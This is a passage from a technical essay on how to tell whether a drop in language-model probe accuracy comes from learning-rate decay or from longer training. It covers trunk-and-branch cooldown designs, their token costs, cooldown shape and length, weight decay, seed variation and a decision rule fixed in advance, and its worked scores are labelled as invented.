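Learning-rate decay probably didn't cause this change. By step 36,000, the model had trained on about 76 billion tokens out of trillions, so a cosine or linear schedule would have lowered the rate by a few percent at most.

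The measure has two weaknesses that matter for an onset test. First, it depends on the scale of the activations. If they all shrink to a fifth of their size, the noise needed to confuse a refitted probe also shrinks to a fifth, even though no information is lost. The study acknowledges this and leaves a correction to future work. Dividing the noise level by the typical size of the layer's activations at each checkpoint would correct for a uniform change of scale. Second, the measure has a ceiling of 10, which late layers reached at every checkpoint the study lists from step 1,000 onward, so their robustness may have changed beyond the range tested. A wider and finer set of noise levels would show whether it did.

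Critical noise also depends on the training text. In the study, fine-tuning an early checkpoint on each of three texts left probe accuracy at 74% or 75%. But average critical noise was 7.4 after fables and fairy tales, 6.9 after a book by Darwin, and 5.6 after repeated statements like "Stealing is wrong". A drop in critical noise at SmolLM3's cooldown would therefore be as hard to attribute as a drop in accuracy, so the OpenSci runs are the better place to look for a drop in critical noise.

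## Training runs that separate decay from training length

Released checkpoints usually come from runs with only one cooldown, and sometimes new training text is introduced at the same time. A researcher who can train her own model, even a small one, can measure the effects of decay and training length separately. She keeps the main run at a constant learning rate. For each token count she wants to measure, she also trains a branch from that run, decaying the learning rate so that the cooldown ends at that count. This gives her two networks at each count, one with decay and one without. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used five such branches to study quantization error, and the same design works for probes.

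### Trunk and branches

Let $A(t,u)$ be probe accuracy on the uncooled trunk after $t$ tokens, and $A(t,c)$ probe accuracy on the cooled branch that ends at $t$. If the cooldown takes a fraction $f$ of the tokens up to $t$, the branch leaves the trunk at $(1-f)\,t$. With a 10% cooldown, the branch that ends at 40 billion tokens leaves at 36 billion, and the trunk covers the same last 4 billion at the full learning rate.

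Over that stretch, the branch and the trunk should differ only in their learning-rate schedules. The branch starts from a copy of the trunk's weights and optimizer state, then trains on the same batches in the same order, with the same weight-decay coefficient. A lab that saves its best text for the cooldown, as the SmolLM3 and OLMo 2 teams did, would have to train the trunk on that text too.

If the trunk run repeats its training text, the repetition might lower a probe score, and that fall would look like an effect of training length in the branch design. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, a 150-million-parameter model trained at a constant learning rate for 100 passes over the same 75 million tokens. Its loss on held-out text reached a minimum on the 16th pass and rose from then on. Having enough text for a single pass avoids this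 problem.

Separating decay from training length requires measuring both checkpoints trained at a constant learning rate and models cooled at several points in training. Some studies have already done one of the two. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), which is about bilingual pretraining on limited data, kept the learning rate constant throughout so that checkpoints from one run would be comparable. With decay, it would have needed a separate run for every point on its curve. The constant rate led to a higher loss than a cooldown would have given. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained eight language models of about 2 billion parameters, cooled them at 5, 8.5 and 11 billion tokens, and ran their benchmarks on the cooled models.

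### Splitting a fall into two parts

Suppose a researcher has a single WSD run and probes it at $t_1$, in the constant phase, and again at $t_2$, after the cooldown. The change she sees is $A(t_2,c)-A(t_1,u)$. Adding and subtracting the missing score $A(t_2,u)$ gives

$$A(t_2,c)-A(t_1,u) = \underbrace{\big[A(t_2,u)-A(t_1,u)\big]}_{\text{training length}} + \underbrace{\big[A(t_2,c)-A(t_2,u)\big]}_{\text{decay}} .$$

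The first bracket compares two points on the trunk, where the learning rate is the same. The second bracket compares two networks that have processed the same tokens. The branch design measures each bracket separately, while a single run gives only their sum. For a cosine run the equation is approximate, because the earlier checkpoint has already gone through some decay.

The table works through five cases with $t_1$ at 40 billion tokens and $t_2$ at 100 billion. All the scores are invented.

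| Case | $A(t_1,u)$ | $A(t_2,u)$ | $A(t_1,c)$ | $A(t_2,c)$ | Single run shows | Training length | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decay | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 |
| All length | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.84 | −0.02 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Cancelling | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Interaction | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 |

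When decay causes the whole fall, the trunk stays at 0.86 however long it trains, and every cooled branch scores 0.83, so stopping sooner would not help. When training length causes the whole fall, the trunk and the branches decline together. Decay then adds a point, so the single run falls by only 2 points, which is less than the harm from longer training. When the two effects cancel, the single run looks flat, and nobody would think to investigate it.

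### When the effect of decay depends on training length

In the first four cases, decay has the same effect at $t_1$ and $t_2$. In the last it costs nothing at 40 billion tokens and 3 points at 100 billion. Statisticians call this an interaction, and measure it as

$$\big[A(t_2,c)-A(t_2,u)\big]-\big[A(t_1,c)-A(t_1,u)\big] ,$$

which is −0.03 here and zero in the other rows.

With an interaction, the split depends on the order of the steps. The equation above follows the trunk first and cools at the end, so it assigns the whole fall to decay. One can equally well cool first and then compare the branches:

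$$A(t_2,c)-A(t_1,u) = \big[A(t_1,c)-A(t_1,u)\big] + \big[A(t_2,c)-A(t_1,c)\big] .$$

This assigns the whole fall to training length. Both answers are valid, because the score falls only after long training and a cooldown together. The researcher should publish all four scores instead of arguing over percentages. The second version is more useful to a laboratory deciding whether to stop sooner, because the laboratory releases cooled models. In the interaction case, stopping at 40 billion tokens would preserve the 3 points.

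There is some evidence that the benefit of learning-rate decay depends on where it starts. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) took five late checkpoints from one run of an image generator and gave each the same 40,000-step cosine decay, from a learning rate of 0.0001 to 0.000001. The decay improved FID, a measure of image quality, at four of the checkpoints and slightly worsened it at the other. Each result averages three sets of generated images, which reduces noise from sampling but not from training, so the one negative result may be due to chance. Either way, a researcher who tested only one checkpoint could have picked that one and seen no benefit from decay.

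Loss spikes are another reason to choose branch points with care. High learning rates make training volatile, and Wen and colleagues found that a cooldown started soon after a spike typically ends with a loss at least 0.01 higher. In one of their 100-million-parameter models, the difference was 0.02. They recommend waiting until the loss has settled or going back to a checkpoint from before the spike. In a probe study, the researcher should shift the branch point by the same amount for every property and seed, before looking at any probe scores.

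### What it costs

Take a trunk of 100 billion tokens with 10% cooldowns that end at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 billion. The cooldowns use 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 billion tokens, which is 30 billion in all. The whole design therefore needs 130 billion tokens. Five separate runs of the same lengths would need

$$20+40+60+80+100 = 300 \text{ billion.}$$

Training only the five cooled models would take 120 billion, because the trunk could stop at 90 billion, where the last branch starts. Training the trunk for the other 10 billion provides the final uncooled score, which is needed to measure the last decay effect.

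For $K$ evenly spaced end points on a trunk of length $T$, the branch design costs

$$T\left(1+\frac{f\,(K+1)}{2}\right),$$

against $T(K+1)/2$ for separate runs. Longer cooldowns reduce the saving, though not by much. At 20% the example costs 160 billion tokens and at 30% it costs 190 billion.

*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, by Hägele and colleagues, estimates that training the Chinchilla models took about $5.6\times10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, and that one run per model size with 10% cooldowns would have taken about $2.4\times10^{23}$.

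### Cosine runs with different end points

When a rise-and-fall curve comes from a run with a cosine schedule, a researcher can test the schedule's effect by training several cosine runs from scratch with different planned lengths. The table shows the learning rate, as a percentage of its peak, in runs of 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens that decay to 10%, leaving out the warmup.

| Tokens so far | 25-billion run | 50-billion run | 100-billion run |
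|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 10 | 55 | 87 |
| 50 billion | finished | 10 | 55 |
| 100 billion | finished | finished | 10 |

Networks in the same row have trained on the same number of tokens. If the score at 25 billion tokens is lowest in the finished run and highest in the longest one, decay is lowering it. Comparing the three finished runs with each other, or the two that are halfway through, varies the training length while keeping the completed fraction of the schedule the same. If those scores fall as the runs get longer, training length is a possible cause.

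Both comparisons are more confounded than their counterparts in the branch design. By 25 billion tokens, the learning rate has averaged about 96% of its peak in the longest run and 55% in the finished run, so the two runs differ in their earlier learning rates as well as their current ones. The finished runs also differ in how long they spent at low rates, the same problem that affected the quantization experiments.

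Training one longer run may not show whether decay or training length causes the fall, because the peak of the probe curve can shift very little. In the invented example for ALBERT, early learning added 50 points and a full linear decay removed 5, which put the peak at about step 150,000 of 1 million. Doubling the planned length halves the speed of the decay, but moves the peak only to about step 167,000. If the loss of 5 points per million steps came from training length instead, the peak would stay at 150,000. Widely spaced checkpoints could easily fail to show this difference.

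The predicted scores differ much more at the end of the runs. If decay is responsible, the 2-million-step run finishes at about the same score as the 1-million-step run, because both went through one full decay. If training length is responsible, the longer run finishes 5 points lower. The researcher should therefore focus on measuring the final scores well.

Comparing a constant schedule with a cosine one also requires choosing peak learning rates. Hägele and colleagues found that, for a 210-million-parameter model, the best rate for the constant phase was about half the best cosine peak. Giving both schedules the same peak isolates the effect of schedule shape but leaves at least one schedule badly tuned. Tuning each separately makes the loss comparison fairer, but the early learning rates then differ as well. The branch design avoids this problem because the trunk and the branches share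 a peak.

### The shape of the cooldown

All the branches need the same cooldown shape. The popular $1-\sqrt q$ curve is a reasonable default. Hägele and colleagues trained a model for 200,000 steps, cooled it every 20,000 steps with either this curve or a straight line, and found that $1-\sqrt q$ gave a lower loss. Its advantage grew with the length of training, so changing the shape between early and late branches could create a spurious trend.

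The shape also affects how much learning a branch does before it ends. The $1-\sqrt q$ curve averages a third of the peak rate. A branch that ends at 100 billion tokens after a 10% cooldown has therefore accumulated as much learning rate as the trunk had at about

$$90+\tfrac13\times 10 \approx 93 \text{ billion tokens.}$$

In the river-valley account, the branch has moved slightly less far along the river than the trunk, although both have processed 100 billion tokens. If the property is still improving on the trunk, this lag accounts for part of the apparent harm from decay. A simple check is to save a trunk checkpoint at 93 billion tokens and compare the branch with it too. If the trunk's score is flat between the two checkpoints, the two comparisons will give the same result.

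If cooldown length is proportional to training length, the cooled branch lags by the same 7% at every end point, so the lag doesn't bias comparisons among cooled branches.

### The length of the cooldown

The evidence on decay length comes from loss measurements, and much of it suggests that the exact fraction of training spent on decay is not critical. Wen and colleagues got closely matching final losses with cooldowns of 8% to 12%. Hägele and colleagues found that the gains from a longer cooldown level off at around 20%, and that 5% was almost enough to match a cosine schedule in their 200,000-step run. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) reports only small benefits from adapting the cooldown length when extending a run. However, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes a test run of about 2 trillion tokens in which the length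 of the decay mattered much more than whether the rate ended at zero or at the usual cosine minimum.

In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 135-million-parameter language model with and without weight decay, under WSD schedules with the same peak rate and total budget. With a cooldown lasting 10% of the run, the model with weight decay finished with the higher loss. With a 30% cooldown, its loss fell below the other model's during the cooldown and finished lower. A researcher who tried only the shorter cooldown would have concluded that weight decay is harmful.

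Their explanation uses a formula for the loss at step $k$:

$$L_k = L_\infty + S(\tau_k) + \sum_{j\le k} K(\tau_k-\tau_j)\,\eta_j^2, \qquad \tau_k=\sum_{j\le k}\eta_j .$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of training can remove. The term $S$ falls as the summed learning rate $\tau$ grows, much like the river part of the loss. The last term adds up the noise from every earlier step, and $K$ shrinks as more learning rate accumulates after that step. A cooldown quickly stops adding new noise, but old noise fades only as $\tau$ grows. Because $\tau$ grows slowly when the rate is low, a short cooldown can end with much of the old noise still there. Liu and colleagues replace $\eta$ with the effective learning rate (the rate divided by the size of the weights). Weight decay keeps the weights small and the effective rate high, so training makes more progress but also has more noise to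 remove.

This result concerns loss and apparently comes from one pair of runs at each cooldown length, but it shows that a short cooldown can reverse a comparison between two models. If noise similarly keeps a probe from detecting a property, a late branch might look worse than an early one after a 10% cooldown and better after a 30% one. Adding 30% branches at 20 and 100 billion tokens would test this and require training on another 36 billion tokens.

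Proportional cooldowns also have a weakness, because later branches spend more tokens at low learning rates. In the example, the first cooldown lasts 2 billion tokens and the last one 10 billion. If decay slowly overwrites a property, the last branch will have lost more of it even if the length of the trunk made no difference. Adding a branch that ends at 100 billion tokens after a cooldown of only 2 billion shows whether the extra low-rate training matters. The short cooldown may leave the loss higher, so that branch's loss should be reported along with its probe score.

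### Weight decay and a trunk that isn't constant

A cooldown weakens AdamW's weight decay along with its updates. At a constant learning rate of 0.0006 and a weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.1, weight decay alone would multiply the trunk's weights by about 0.55 over 10,000 steps. Over a $1-\sqrt q$ cooldown of the same length, it would multiply them by about 0.82. The decay effect $A(t,c)-A(t,u)$ includes this difference, as it should when the question is what an ordinary cooldown does.

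To find out whether the weaker shrinkage matters, the researcher can decay the learning rate in another branch while raising $\lambda$ to keep $\eta\lambda$ constant. The learning rate must stop above zero, because otherwise $\lambda$ would have to grow without limit. If it stops at 10% of its peak, $\lambda$ ends up ten times as large.

A related problem is that the trunk's effective learning rate can fall while its nominal rate stays constant. The effect can be large. Liu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate of a 124-million-parameter model without weight decay so that its effective rate followed that of a run with weight decay. Because the weights kept growing, the learning rate had to climb to about 0.04 before the final decay, compared with a usual peak of 0.0018 for that model in their experiments. With the adjustment, the two loss curves differed by only 0.0048 on average.

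The researcher can use the same trick on the trunk, setting $\eta$ in proportion to the size of the weights instead of holding it constant. This keeps the effective rate constant, so if the probe score still falls, a declining effective rate is an unlikely cause. In 26 comparisons, Liu and colleagues found that runs with very different learning rates but the same effective rate had nearly the same loss throughout, with average gaps below 0.005. The match was much worse when they removed certain normalization layers and froze the adjustable scales in the others. They also caution that models with matching loss need not have matching representations, so the adjusted trunk is an extra check and shouldn't replace the ordinary one.

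### Why WSD-S doesn't work as a trunk

In WSD-S, a variant of WSD, Wen and colleagues return to the high learning rate directly from a cooled checkpoint. Producing cooled models at 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 steps this way takes 50,000 steps in total, against 53,750 for ordinary WSD. However, WSD-S does not give the same measurements, because every "uncooled" score after the first cooldown comes from a network that has already been through at least one decay.

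Suppose a cooldown at 20 billion tokens permanently lowers a probe score from 0.86 to 0.83, and training length has no effect. At 40 billion tokens, an ordinary trunk would still score 0.86, but the WSD-S run would score 0.83, even with its learning rate back at the peak. The researcher would then mistake the cooldown's effect for a 3-point effect of training length, which is the error the design was supposed to prevent.

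WSD-S is a useful addition because comparing a re-warmed branch with the ordinary trunk at the same token count shows whether the effect of decay is reversible. If their scores match again after some time at the high rate, the cooldown did no lasting harm to the property. Keeping the branch at the high rate for 10 billion tokens requires only that much extra training.

### Seeds

A trunk and its branches share an initialisation and a data order, so comparing them gives a fairly precise estimate of the decay effect for that trunk. But a trunk with another seed might behave differently. In Liu and colleagues' 124-million-parameter model, changing only the initialisation shifted the loss curve by 0.011 on average, and changing only the data order shifted it by 0.016. The second shift is almost as large as the penalty that Wen and colleagues measured for cooling right after a spike.

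Seed variation in probe scores has to be measured separately. A first step that takes little compute is to probe the final checkpoints of the MultiBERTs and the PolyPythias, a set of small Pythia models trained with different seeds. This would show how much scores vary when only the seed changes, but it can't separate decay from training length.

The number of trunks sets the smallest effect that the study can detect. If a fall in accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, then three trunks give a 95% confidence interval of

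$$\pm\,4.30\times\frac{1}{\sqrt3} \approx \pm 2.5 \text{ points,}$$

and five give about ±1.2 points. The multiplier 4.30 is so large because three runs say little about the true spread. Five full designs would cost 650 billion tokens. A researcher with less to spend could run the five-branch version once and then add trunks with branches at only two end points. With end points at 40 and 100 billion tokens, each additional trunk costs 114 billion.

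Fitting the probe many times on one checkpoint, or on many labelled sentences, makes that network's score more precise but doesn't replace additional trunks.

### A rule fixed in advance

A researcher who tests several layers, properties, end points and cooldown lengths will almost certainly find a fall in at least one probe score. She should write down one main comparison before looking at the scores, including the probe, the layer, $t_1$ and $t_2$. If she wants $t_1$ to be the peak of the curve, she can locate the peak on one trunk and test the fall on the others, so that a checkpoint that scored highest by chance doesn't exaggerate the fall.

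She also needs to decide what counts as no effect, because a difference may miss statistical significance only because she trained too few seeds. With five trunks, one workable rule is to call a change a fall if its whole 95% interval lies below zero, and no fall if the whole interval lies above −2 points. A change that meets both conditions is real but small, and counts as no fall. The verdict then depends on three changes.

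| Trunk, $t_1$ to $t_2$ | Cooled branches, $t_1$ to $t_2$ | Trunk to branch at $t_2$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fall | No fall | Fall | Decay |
| Fall | Fall | No fall | Training length |
| Fall | Fall | Fall | Both |
| No fall | Fall | Fall | Interaction |

Any other pattern, or an interval too wide to classify, is inconclusive. The 2-point limit is arbitrary and should depend on the size of the fall in the original curve. An interaction is harder to detect than the other effects because it combines four scores. If the scores have independent errors of equal size, the interaction's standard error is about 1.4 times that of a difference between two scores.

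### Existing comparisons of schedules

No published study seems to fit the same probes to one language model trained under two learning-rate schedules and compare them at equal token counts, although an appendix may contain such a comparison. The closest studies compare schedules on one architecture but measure something else.

*Training and Inference Dynamics of PLDR-LLMs* (2026) comes closest to separating the effects of decay and training length on a network's internals. It trained two configurations of an experimental language model from four initialisations each, once at a constant learning rate and once with a cosine schedule, and compared the two schedules after 8,192 and 32,768 updates. The schedules produced consistent differences in every condition the study calls collective. For example, row contrast and row energy, two statistics of the model's internal maps, were higher under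 the cosine schedule.

Decay can't have caused all of these differences. The cosine runs had a warmup of 2,000 updates, and the constant runs started at the full rate. At the first comparison the cosine rate was still about 90% of its peak, so a difference at that point probably comes more from the warmup. The study notes that it compares complete histories of the learning rate and doesn't isolate the rate at any one moment. Branching both kinds of run from a shared trunk would have removed the warmup difference.

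Two other comparisons show why loss is a poor guide to what a probe would find. *Don't Pay Attention* (2025) trained a language model called Avey on 10 billion tokens with a constant rate and with a cosine schedule, both peaking at 0.001. The cosine run had lower loss, 3.218 against 3.308, but the constant run did slightly better on benchmarks. Hägele and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens under four schedules. Cosine decay to 10% of the peak averaged 46.26 on benchmarks and cosine decay to zero averaged 45.88, although decaying to zero had improved the loss in their smaller models. The two schedules with a 20% cooldown averaged 46.20 and 46.23. These gaps are small enough to be noise. Some benchmarks improved when the cooldown began, while others did not.

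In older work on image classifiers, You et al. trained a network on CIFAR-10 several times, cutting the learning rate at different epochs, and once without any cut. Accuracy jumped after each cut, while the run without a cut levelled off and never reached the accuracy of the others. Training length alone therefore didn't produce the improvement. When they used the whole dataset for every update, which removes the noise from sampling batches, cutting the rate made almost no difference.

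You et al. also built a dataset with separate simple and complex patterns, and compared a run with decay to three runs that each held the learning rate constant at the level of one of its stages. These controls address whether a low rate has its effect only after a long phase at a high one, a question that trunk and branches leave open. They scored the network's own answers for each kind of pattern. Fitting a linear probe for each pattern to the same runs would be a small experiment by current standards and would come close to the missing test.
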